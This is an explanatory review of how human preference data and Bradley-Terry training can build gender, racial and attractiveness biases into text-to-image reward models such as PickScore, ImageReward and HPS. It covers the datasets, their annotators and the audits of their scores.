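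Corrections after training can have side effects. Al Sahili and colleagues removed the gender and race directions from CLIP's text embeddings, a method similar to the word embedding correction described earlier. In OpenAI's smaller model, gender skew in crime labels on FairFace fell from 1.19 to 0.11, but racial skew rose from 1.81 to 2.95 and the share of faces given a crime label rose from 8% to 28%.

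## How people's choices between images become a reward score

CLIP first learns from hundreds of millions of captions that people wrote for other reasons. To turn it into a reward model, developers collect prompts, generate several images for each, ask people which image they prefer and train the model to predict their answers. These preferences come from far fewer people than the captions do, in one case only 57.

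### Collecting the choices

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app in which users type a prompt and get two images. The user picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, so the same image can win several comparisons in a row.

Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *ImageReward*, instead took prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and the resulting images. Workers ranked four to nine images for each prompt. Ranking four images without ties yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36, so the dataset, ImageRewardDB, has almost 137,000 comparisons from only 8,878 prompts.

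*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) also used rankings for its dataset, HPDv2. One contractor ranked the four images for each training prompt, while ten people ranked the images for each test prompt. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) expanded HPDv2 into HPDv3 by adding images from newer generators, high-quality photographs, and choices that users of the commercial image generator Midjourney had made among its outputs.

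| Dataset | Who chose | Comparisons | Source of the images | What the instructions asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 app users | 583,747 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | The image the user personally preferred |
| ImageRewardDB | Workers at an annotation company | 136,892 | Stable Diffusion | Fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
| HPDv2 | 57 contractors | 798,090 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2, photographs; five more generators for testing | "Universal and personal aesthetic appeal", covering image quality and fit to the prompt |
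| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, and Midjourney users | 1.17 million | 16 generators, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, and photographs | The preferred image, considering detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities |

The Pick-a-Pic figures describe the version used to train PickScore. A later version has more than a million comparisons.

The instructions also rank these criteria for cases where they conflict. HPDv2 annotators are told to choose a more attractive and realistic image over one that fits the prompt better, and to consider fit only when two images are about equally appealing. In ImageRewardDB, fidelity and harmlessness usually take priority over fit to the prompt. The wording of the question can affect how much people favour good-looking faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) found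 that people favoured these faces more when asked for their aesthetic preference than when asked about fidelity or quality (p = 0.028).

Workers on ImageRewardDB could also mark an image as defaming a protected group, such as a race or sex. Xu and colleagues report that no worker ever did. This is weak evidence that the images were unbiased, because a single picture of a male engineer isn't defamatory, even if nearly all the engineers pictured are men.

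### Who the annotators were

None of the four papers reports the annotators' countries or ethnicity. Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and published anonymous user IDs without gender or age. The only personal detail reported about ImageRewardDB's workers is that 95.8% had at least a college-level education.

HPDv2's contractors were 25 men and 32 women, and only seven were 35 or older. *HPSv3* reports in its supplement that 56% of HPDv3's annotators were women and 89% were between 18 and 40, and presents their familiarity with current fashion trends as an advantage.

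Many of the annotators for ImageRewardDB and for Wu and colleagues' dataset were probably in China, judging images made from mostly English prompts. The ImageRewardDB guidelines mention Chinese translations of the prompts and what people consider inappropriate in "the Chinese cultural environment". Wu and colleagues list wages in yuan and warn contractors about names that machine translation may garble.

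The gender and age figures for HPDv2 describe the staff as a group. Wu and colleagues didn't record who made each choice, so nobody can check whether the women and men chose differently, or whether a few people made most of the choices. Pick-a-Pic does have user IDs, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used them to fit a separate reward to each of the 631 most active users, but they can't be used to compare women with men.

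Screening may have made the annotators more alike. Xu and colleagues rejected applicants whose test answers agreed too little with those of the researchers and other annotators. Annotators for HPDv3 had to match the judgments of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Such tests exclude careless people, but they can also exclude people with different tastes. Wu and colleagues could still hire a low-scoring applicant who explained their choices well.

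### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each image a score r and assumes that the probability of choosing image A over image B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 0.6 more than B, the probability is about 65%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss, which for each comparison is

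loss = −log P(chosen image preferred to rejected image)

In this example, the loss is 0.44 if the annotator chooses A and 1.04 if the annotator chooses B. The larger loss makes training adjust the scores more strongly to match the choice. Kirstain et al. and Wu et al. write their loss in a different form, but the supplement to *HPSv3* shows that it is equivalent for any clear choice. For a tie, PickScore's loss has a target of 50%, which pulls the two scores together.

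Suppose that people see many pairs of pictures that are equally good and differ only in the group of the person shown. They choose the picture of the first group 55% of the time. If the model predicts this choice with probability P, its average loss is

−0.55 × log P − 0.45 × log(1 − P)

The loss is lowest when P is 0.55. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in scores gives log(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. The reward model therefore learns to score pictures of the first group about 0.20 higher, although they are no better. A 60% preference would produce a gap of 0.41, and a 75% preference a gap of 1.10.

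These score gaps add together. If a picture would win 60% of comparisons on quality alone and also shows the favoured group, its total lead is 0.61 and its predicted win rate is about 65%.

A gap of 0.20 has little effect on a single choice, but it is comparable to differences that developers care about. On photographic prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scores an average of only 0.19 higher than version 1.4 on HPSv2, the reward model trained on HPDv2. PickScore and HPSv2 calculate their scores by dividing a cosine similarity by CLIP's temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, the scale Wu and colleagues use for their published results, a gap of 0.20 is a difference of 0.002 in cosine similarity. Such a gap can matter more once developers train a generator to raise the score.

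Real data rarely isolate a preference this cleanly. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split at two standard errors would take about 400 comparisons between otherwise equal pictures. Most real pairs also differ in pose, lighting and quality, so the model may learn part of a preference for a group as a preference for one of these features, or the reverse.

HPSv3, the reward model trained on HPDv3, predicts a bell curve of plausible scores for each image rather than a single score. It then averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both images' curves. Wide curves move the prediction towards 50%, which is meant to make the model less confident about pairs that annotators label inconsistently.

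### The starting models

PickScore starts from CLIP-H, a large OpenCLIP model. HPSv2 starts from an OpenCLIP model of the same size, pretrained on LAION-2B. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model pretrained on images and text, and combines information from the image and the prompt before it calculates a score. HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, a larger vision-language model.

Preference training is brief compared with pretraining. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons, which took less than an hour on eight processors. Wu and colleagues used the same number of steps and kept 12 of the 32 layers in CLIP's image encoder and 13 of the 24 in its text encoder unchanged. Xu and colleagues kept 70% of BLIP's layers unchanged because the model otherwise fitted its training examples too closely.

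Two experiments suggest how much the starting model contributes. CLIP predicted 65.1% of the choices in HPDv2's test set without preference training, while HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on people's choices, predicted 83.3%. When Wu and colleagues froze every layer of the image encoder during this training, accuracy still reached 78.4%. So almost three-quarters of the improvement didn't require changing those layers, which suggests that CLIP's image embeddings already contained much of the information needed to predict people's choices. Xu and colleagues found that a BLIP model trained on 1,000 prompts predicted choices as well as a CLIP model trained on 8,000 (both about 63%). Because these experiments measured only accuracy, we can't tell from them how much social bias survives the training.

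### Where bias can enter

Bias can enter a reward model through the pool of images, the prompts, people's choices and the model that training starts from. Abdel Magid and colleagues give a similar list and add that the training procedure may also distort the scores.

The pool of images limits which preferences annotators can express. Suppose a generator draws women for 10% of its engineers, as in the example from the first section. If the two pictures in each pair are drawn independently, 81% of the pairs show two men, 1% show two women and only 18% show one of each. Most choices between engineers therefore contain no information about whether people prefer the man or the woman.

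Differences between generators can also bias the reward model. Pick-a-Pic's users usually preferred images from Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to those from Stable Diffusion 2.1. If Dreamlike also tended to draw younger people, PickScore could learn to reward youth even if users had chosen Dreamlike's images only for their sharpness. Ma and colleagues selected the photographs in HPDv3 with another model, an aesthetic predictor, and kept only the 10% in each category that scored highest. If that predictor gives higher scores to photographs of some groups, those groups will be overrepresented among the photographs kept.

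Prompts determine which people and situations appear in the images. About 38% of the prompts in ImageRewardDB are about people. Wu and colleagues found that under 5% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic occurred more than 50 times, but these accounted for 35% of the comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues reduced this effect by giving repeated prompts less weight in training. They also blocked sexual phrases and banned users who generated sexual content, but acknowledge that some remained. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an audit that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

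For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts from DiffusionDB to remove references to artists, websites and image quality. About 15% of the original prompts named the same artist, Greg Rutkowski. The researchers note that the rewriting may introduce its own biases, though they found no sign of this.

Annotators may also favour pictures of some people for reasons unrelated to quality, and instructions that ask for personal preference or aesthetic appeal allow this. This is the only one of the four routes in which the bias comes from the labels themselves.

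The starting model matters most where the labels provide little information. If almost no pair shows a female and a male engineer, preference training provides little signal for correcting CLIP's association between engineers and men.

### What an average hides

A reward model gives each image one score, regardless of who is looking at it. The 55% preference in the earlier example could mean that every annotator slightly prefers the first group. It could also mean that half of the annotators choose that group 90% of the time and the other half only 20%, which also averages 55%. The fitted gap is 0.20 in both cases, although in the second case it doesn't match the preferences of either half.

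Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choice but is not given to the model. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, Bradley-Terry scores rank options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others.

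A Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose three-quarters of annotators would rate picture A 4 out of 5 and picture B 3, while the other quarter find A demeaning and would rate it 1 and B 5. A wins 75% of comparisons and gets a score 1.10 higher than B's, but B has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3.25. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained on ratings would learn these averages, provided the ratings reflect how much each picture matters to people.

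One hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer other information to details of Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need them.

Annotators often disagree about which image is better. Two annotators chose the same image 65% of the time in ImageRewardDB and 78% in HPDv2's test set, where some images come from weak generators and are easy to reject. Wu and colleagues say that it is usually hard to tell whether such disagreement is noise or a difference in taste. From their newly annotated pairs, Ma and colleagues kept only those with a confidence level above 95% to train HPSv3. This filter removes noise, but also pairs on which different groups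 consistently disagree.

Studies that record who gave each rating have found such differences, though they asked about safety or fit to the prompt rather than general preference. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that Black raters systematically disagreed with other groups about whether generated images were safe. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), the youngest and oldest annotators' average ratings of how well images fitted their prompts differed by 0.07, compared with 0.01 between groups formed at random. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) breaks down its harm ratings by gender, age and ethnicity, a breakdown that isn't possible with the four preference datasets.

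*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) compared HPSv2's scores with ratings from three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. A representative of each organisation rated generated images on how well they showed the community as it wished to appear. The researchers then trained a separate scoring model on up to 300 of these ratings and tested it on new images. The table shows how closely each model's ranking matched the representative's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

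| Community | HPSv2 | Community's own model |
|---|---|---|
| People with vision impairments, Kenya | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| People of short stature, Kenya | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Little people, United States | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The first difference is within the margin of error, but the other two are large. HPSv2 was at a disadvantage because its annotators had answered a more general question. In each community, the same representative rated both the training and the test images, so the community's model may partly reflect one person's taste. However, the representatives had first worked out with other members how the community wanted to appear.

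## Whether the choices themselves favour some people over others

To find out whether preference labels add their own bias, researchers have to look at the choices people made. Cai and colleagues counted choices in two existing datasets, and Mannering and colleagues ran an experiment with faces. A few other studies compare how people of different genders, races or countries judge the same pictures.

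### Men and women in existing datasets

Cai and colleagues searched HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic for pictures of people doing any of 42 activities, such as baking, fishing or praying. GPT-4o-mini extracted the activity and any gender or ethnicity from each caption, and three vision-language models labelled the people in the pictures. This left 28,783 comparisons in HPDv2 and 14,958 in Pick-a-Pic. The researchers then took the comparisons that paired a picture of a man with one of a woman, and checked which gender people chose more often for each activity.

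In HPDv2, annotators chose men more often for 18 of the 26 activities with suitable pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, users chose women more often for 11 of 18 activities. Cai and colleagues conclude that HPDv2 consistently favours men and that Pick-a-Pic tends to favour women.

A sign test shows how easily chance could produce such counts. If people had no preference, each activity would be equally likely to lean towards men or women. A split at least as uneven as HPDv2's 18 to 8 would then occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's 11 to 7 about 48% of the time (p = 0.48). The HPDv2 count is therefore weak evidence of a preference, and the Pick-a-Pic count is hardly evidence at all. A difference of one activity also affects the result. Another count in the paper's appendix has 18 activities leaning towards men and 7 towards women, which would lower p to 0.04.

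However, counting activities discards most of the information. An activity for which men won 51% of the comparisons counts as much as one for which they won 90%, and an activity with ten comparisons counts as much as one with a thousand. If each activity had 25 comparisons and annotators chose the man 55% of the time, men would come out ahead for about 69% of the activities, or 18 out of 26. The HPDv2 result is compatible with both a modest preference for men and no preference.

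A better test would use the individual comparisons. With 2,000 man-woman pairs, a 55% preference would be more than four standard errors from an even split. Cai and colleagues report the total number of comparisons but not how many paired a man with a woman. The comparisons aren't independent, because many share a picture or come from the same annotator. The test would have to group them by prompt and by annotator, but HPDv2 has no annotator IDs.

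Such a test would also have to account for the prompt's wording. If a prompt mentions a fisherman and one picture shows a woman, annotators may reject that picture because it doesn't match the prompt. Cai and colleagues don't describe removing prompts that name a gender, so a dataset with more prompts about men could appear to favour men even if its annotators had no such bias. The same could happen if the better generators produced more pictures of men, but comparing only pictures from the same generator would remove this second problem.

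### The share of White people among preferred pictures

Cai and colleagues also report that the choices in both datasets strongly favour White people, who account for 43.34% in HPDv2 and 40.08% in Pick-a-Pic. East Asian and Indian people come next. Equal shares across the seven ethnic categories would be about 14% each, so the shares for White people look high.

But people can choose only from the pictures they are offered. When every comparison has two pictures, a group's share of all the pictures is the average of its share among the chosen and its share among the rejected. The same 43% among the chosen pictures can therefore mean three different things:

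| White share of all pictures offered | White share of chosen pictures | White share of rejected pictures | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 43% | 33% | For White people |
| 43% | 43% | 43% | None |
| 50% | 43% | 57% | Against White people |

The appendix doesn't show which row applies. Its table gives one percentage per group and dataset, with no figures for rejected pictures or for all pictures offered, and the caption describes the numbers only as an "ethnicity distribution". White people make up more than half of those with a clear race label in LAION-400M, and Stable Diffusion was trained on similar data, so their share of the pictures offered to annotators could easily have been above 43%.

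The same problem affects the paper's results for single activities, such as a preference for Black people baking and East Asian people fishing, because the generators may have produced more such pictures. For gender, Cai and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing a man and a woman within each pair. The 43% and 40% aren't evidence that annotators had a racial preference, but this could be tested in the same way, using pairs in which only one picture shows a White person.

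### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online for an experiment and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the four faces in each of 20 sets. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their "aesthetic preference". All participants then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face was, from 0 to 100.

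The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set. Neither could contain image-generation errors, so someone judging only fidelity should have had little reason to favour the more attractive person. Yet participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). They also tended to favour faces they found more trustworthy, though the evidence for this was weaker. Familiarity made no significant difference.

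The previous section mentioned a stronger tendency under the aesthetic wording. That result comes from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the direction the researchers expected. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056 instead of 0.028, so the effect of the wording is less certain than the effect of attractiveness. Participants who took longer showed less of the bias, but this trend was not statistically significant.

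The researchers acknowledge a weakness in having participants rate the faces after ranking them. Someone who has just ranked a face first may rate it as more attractive to be consistent. None of the photographs was labelled "blurry" in the collection, but they could still differ in quality in subtler ways. For example, flattering light could make both the picture and the face look better.

Mannering and colleagues also simulated how this preference could affect a leaderboard. Public leaderboards for image generators often use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more for beating a higher-rated opponent. The researchers treated real and generated faces as two teams that each started at 1,500 points. They selected less attractive real faces and more attractive generated ones, then replayed the participants' choices 10,000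 times in random order. They also ran the simulation with the attractiveness reversed.

| Average attractiveness of the faces | Lead when asked about fidelity | Lead when asked about aesthetic preference | Lead for all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 34.1, generated 67.9 | Generated by 117 | Generated by 131 | Generated by 124 |
| Real 63.5, generated 53.7 | Generated by 3 | Real by 24 | Real by 12 |

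A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons, and a lead of 12 points to winning about 52%. Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, so a 124-point lead would equal a gap of about 0.71 between two reward scores. The lead is much smaller in the reverse case partly because the two teams differed by only 10 points in attractiveness, compared with 34 in the main case. When the researchers repeated the simulation with other differences in attractiveness, the real faces' ratings generally rose as those faces became more attractive relative to the generated ones.

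The simulation used only portraits, in pairs selected to have these differences. On a real leaderboard, many prompts do not involve faces, and generators may differ less in how attractive they make faces. Mannering and colleagues therefore present the 124 points as a sign of a possible weakness, not as an estimate of how much existing leaderboards are distorted.

### From attractiveness to gender and race

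Annotators can find people of any group attractive, so a preference for attractive faces favours one gender or race only if they rate that group as more attractive on average. Mannering and colleagues didn't compare their participants' ratings of women and men, or of different racial groups.

Their simulation allows a rough estimate of how large such a difference would have to be. Between the two cases in the table, the lead changes by about 136 Elo points and the difference in attractiveness by about 44 points, or roughly three Elo points for each point of attractiveness. At that rate, a group that annotators rated ten points more attractive than another would win about 54% of otherwise equal comparisons. This estimate comes from selected pairs, so it gives an order of magnitude at most. Still, it suggests that a moderate difference in ratings could produce the kind of 55% preference used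 as an example in the previous section.

The paper's only link to gender and race is indirect. When the researchers steered or trained generators with reward models, the faces became more attractive. They also tended to become younger and more often female, and in one case more often White. The reward models may have learned from people's choices to associate these features with attractiveness, or they may have inherited the association from pretraining.

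Average ratings of attractiveness also depend on who gives them. Mannering and colleagues say the labels they used to train an attractiveness predictor reflect the judgments of particular groups of annotators, not an objective property of faces. A more direct experiment would ask people to choose between faces from different groups that other people had rated equally attractive. If people still chose one group more often, attractiveness couldn't explain the difference.

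### Annotators' own gender, race and country

If people judge pictures differently depending on their background, a dataset's bias could depend on whom its creators hire. The main preference datasets lack the information to test this, so the evidence comes from other kinds of judgment.

The largest study is *Whose View of Safety?*, in which 637 people rated how harmful they found 1,000 generated images with their prompts. The researchers recruited about equal numbers from 30 groups, combining two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. They calculated the probability that a member of one group would give a higher harm rating than a member of another, with 0.5 meaning no difference.

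| Groups compared | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Aged 18–27 higher than aged 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the largest was modest and the one for age was negligible. They may also be larger than they would be for ordinary pictures, because the images came from a challenge in which people tried to make generators produce unsafe content, and the researchers prioritised images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

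Combining characteristics revealed more than looking at each separately. The researchers divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means its members share a distinctive view. The value was 1.04 for women and 0.98 for men, but 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, similarly high values for Black raters came mainly from their disagreement with other groups. A team with equal numbers of women and men could therefore still miss a view common among young Black raters.

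Annotators' choices may also depend on where they live. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 judgments from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. Annotators in different regions agreed less about which of two pictures was more appealing than about which looked more like a third picture. They tended to agree on appeal when one picture was clearly of lower quality, and agreed less when both were good. If this also holds for pictures of people, annotators' tastes, including any preference for a particular group, may matter more as generators improve, because fewer choices will depend on obvious errors.

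Hall and colleagues also found that outsiders often accepted stereotypes that local people rejected. For example, annotators outside Africa and Southeast Asia were more likely to regard rural scenes and basic infrastructure as representative of those regions. The pictures showed things such as bags, cars and dogs, not people. Only one person from each region judged each picture, so a disagreement over a single picture could reflect individual taste as easily as regional taste.

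*Back to the Communities* (2025) did use pictures of people, but its groups of evaluators were very small. Three evaluators judged a generated picture of a person in Nigeria. The woman found it demeaning and rated her satisfaction 2 out of 5, while the two men didn't and gave it 4 and 5. Agreement was high in the Irish and Pakistani groups, both made up of women in the same age range. The researchers suggest that similar backgrounds lead to more agreement, although the groups also judged different countries' pictures.

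None of these studies tests whether people prefer pictures of their own gender or race. Such a preference would not easily explain the HPDv2 result, because 32 of that dataset's 57 contractors were women, yet pictures of men won for most activities. The women may have made fewer of the choices, but such a small imbalance between the numbers of women and men would have a limited effect anyway. Suppose women chose the picture of a woman 55% of the time and men did so 45% of the time. If everyone made the same number of choices, the team would choose the woman 50.6% of the time.

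### Effects of generated images on people's choices

People who judge generated images have usually seen many others, which may influence their judgment. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using the prompt for a headshot of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the images Stable Diffusion generated, far above their share of the profession. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

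Participants first saw six photographs at a time, showing one man and one woman from each racial group (White, Asian and Black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. The researchers had balanced the photographs for age and attractiveness, so neither should explain the choices. Participants then repeatedly saw three of Stable Diffusion's pictures for 1.5 seconds before doing the first task again. A control group saw abstract fractal patterns instead.

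After seeing the generated pictures, participants chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In the control group, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.02), and a follow-up experiment gave similar results. Guilbeault and colleagues found a change in the same direction after people searched for pictures on Google.

This could create a feedback loop in preference labels. Annotators who have seen many pictures of White male managers may start to judge such pictures a better match for the prompt, and their labels would then train the next generator to produce more of them. But Glickman and Sharot asked participants who was likely to have a given job, not which picture was better. Participants also knew that the pictures showed AI-generated financial managers, so some may have guessed the purpose of the experiment. How long the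 effect lasts is unknown.

The other half of such a loop is what a model learns from slightly biased labels. In another experiment, 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then varied the accuracy of the training labels:

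| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | "Sad" labels above 50% | The network's "sad" answers above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with slightly more "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

When labels are random, the faces contain no information about the answer, so the network makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common label. A three-point bias in the labels then becomes the largest possible bias in the network's answers. Preference labels are noisy too, because annotators often disagree.

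A Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't have to amplify a bias in this way, because it learns how often people choose each picture instead of giving a single answer. Amplification can come later, when a developer generates several pictures and keeps only the one with the highest score. If two pictures are otherwise equally good, even a small gap in score means the developer always keeps the one showing the favoured group.

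## How reward models and aesthetic scores rate pictures of different people

Researchers test whether a trained reward model favours some groups by having it score pictures of different people under the same prompt and comparing the scores. This doesn't require training or steering an image generator.

### Scoring matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues used three existing datasets of computer-generated pictures. CausalFace contains portraits that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people in occupational settings, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and surroundings. They compared models including PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and VQAScore. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model answers "Yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. Some prompts named an occupation ("A photo of a nurse") and others named a quality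 ("A photo of a dishonest person"). Many of the qualities came from psychologists' models of stereotypes.

For each combination of reward model, dataset and prompt, the researchers fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

Suppose that, for the prompt "A photo of a nurse", pictures of White men score 0 on average, White women 0.4, Black men −0.2 and Black women 0. With White men as the baseline, the gender coefficient is 0.4 and the race coefficient is −0.2. Their sum gives a predicted score of 0.2 for Black women. The actual score is 0, so the interaction coefficient is −0.2. Separate comparisons of women with men and of Black with White people would miss this extra penalty for Black women.

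The researchers first rescaled each model's scores on each dataset to have a standard deviation of 1. A coefficient of 0.4 therefore means a gap of 0.4 standard deviations. It doesn't measure how many people would choose one picture over the other. Like the effect size d, it can be large even when the raw gap is tiny, if the scores otherwise vary little.

A second analysis used ranks. Within each matched set, the highest-scoring picture got rank 1, and the researchers averaged each racial group's ranks over both genders and all sets. Average ranks reveal a consistent order even when the score differences are tiny, but they don't measure how large those differences are.

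HPS and ImageReward scored pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, and both scored White men above White women. CLIP generally scored pictures of Black people lowest. PickScore's scores differed less by race.

VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive prompts but significantly lower for negative ones, for which it ranked Black people above them. This would be expected if the model associated flattering words with White people and unflattering words with Black people. HPS and ImageReward instead seem to give pictures of White people the same bonus whether the prompt is positive or negative.

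### Whether the images are really matched

A bonus that doesn't depend on the prompt could also come from differences in image quality. HPS and ImageReward learned to reward quality, and the generators behind the test pictures may have drawn White people better. If pictures of Asian people had slightly more distorted eyes or duller lighting, a model that judged only quality would rank them lowest whatever the prompt said. The order was consistent across three separately made datasets, which makes this explanation less likely, but generators trained on similar web data could share the same weakness. Cai and colleagues, who made their own test pictures with the generator FLUX, also say they don't assume it is free of bias.

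Random differences, such as an earring in one picture, mostly average out over many sets, but systematic differences don't. Abdel Magid and colleagues argue that perfectly controlled pictures of this kind don't exist, because nobody can define what a person would look like if only their race were different.

An audit of a different bias shows what stricter checks would involve. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested whether adding irrelevant details changes the ratings that vision-language models give to edited images. They argue that a change in rating counts as bias only if the added detail left the quality of the edit intact. They checked this with human annotators and with automatic validators that they had first tested on deliberately damaged images. They also ran images through the same procedure without adding a detail, to measure how much the procedure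 alone changed the ratings. A demographic audit could include a similar check by editing a picture of a White woman to show a different White woman. If the score changed as much as it did when the edit changed her perceived race, the editing itself would explain the change.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) took another approach, editing only facial features related to race and gender in photographs and keeping the clothes and background fixed. The 480 images cover six occupations and ten demographic groups. Five vision-language models still treated the groups differently when they had to choose between people, guess their social and economic position or recommend a salary. The size of the disparities depended heavily on the task. Differences in clothing and background therefore can't explain all such disparities, though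 none of the three tasks asked for a score of image quality.

### Occupations and employment shares

In Abdel Magid and colleagues' regressions, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps between women and men named an occupation, across the reward models. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the prompts named one, because if most did, occupations would fill many of the top 30 places by chance. In SocialCounterfactuals, words that suggest threat, submission or sexuality, such as "thug", "meek" and "seductive", also produced large gaps.

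Reward models tended to score pictures higher when the person's gender matched that of most US workers in the occupation. Researchers disagree about whether this pattern is a mistake, and the answer depends on what the score is for.

If the score is meant to measure how well a picture fits the prompt, the pattern is an error, because a picture of a man in a nurse's uniform on a hospital ward shows a nurse just as well as one of a woman there. If the score is instead an estimate of what the picture shows, training on captions would be expected to produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of "nurse".

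The differences between datasets support the second reading. The gaps were largest in CausalFace, which contains only faces, so a reward model given the prompt "a nurse" must judge almost entirely by the person's appearance. They were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and settings show the occupation. A sensible guesser would also rely less on general frequencies when it has more direct evidence. Rescaling the scores within each dataset may explain part of the difference, because the same raw gap would look larger among portraits that vary little apart from the face. But a guesser who can see the uniform should have almost no need to consider the person's gender, so any gap that remains is hard to defend.

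Labour statistics also don't explain an asymmetry in the scores. The reward models scored men higher even for a substantial number of occupations in which most workers are women, but they didn't score women higher for occupations in which most workers are men. A surplus of men in the training pictures wouldn't necessarily cause this, because a general surplus cancels out in CLIP's ideal solution. The asymmetry looks more like a general bonus for men on top of the occupational associations, which employment shares can't justify.

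Even a score that closely follows employment shares doesn't reproduce them when a developer uses it to select pictures. Suppose a generator draws 80% of nurses as women, and the reward model scores women slightly higher when the pictures are otherwise equal. If the developer generates four such pictures and keeps the one with the highest score, it shows a man only when all four do, which happens 0.16% of the time.

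### Editing one facial attribute at a time

Matched sets compare whole people, so they don't show which features of a face raise its score. To test this, Mannering and colleagues edited individual features in 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ. They used a diffusion autoencoder, which can encode a picture and redraw it with changes, to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, from "pale skin" to "wearing a hat". They edited each attribute in each portrait at four random strengths, producing 16,000 images. Seven models scored the images with the caption "a photo of a face", and the researchers calculated how closely the scores followed the strength of each edit.

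| Model | Correlation of score with "attractive" | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes −0.39, wearing necklace −0.34 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Not among the five strongest | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |
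| CLIP | Not among the five strongest | Heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |

The first five models learned from people's choices between images. In four of them, "attractive" had the strongest correlation with the score among the 40 attributes, though in MPS it tied with "pointy nose" at two decimal places. These correlations measure how consistently the score rises with the edit, so even a tiny increase would give a high value if it were consistent.

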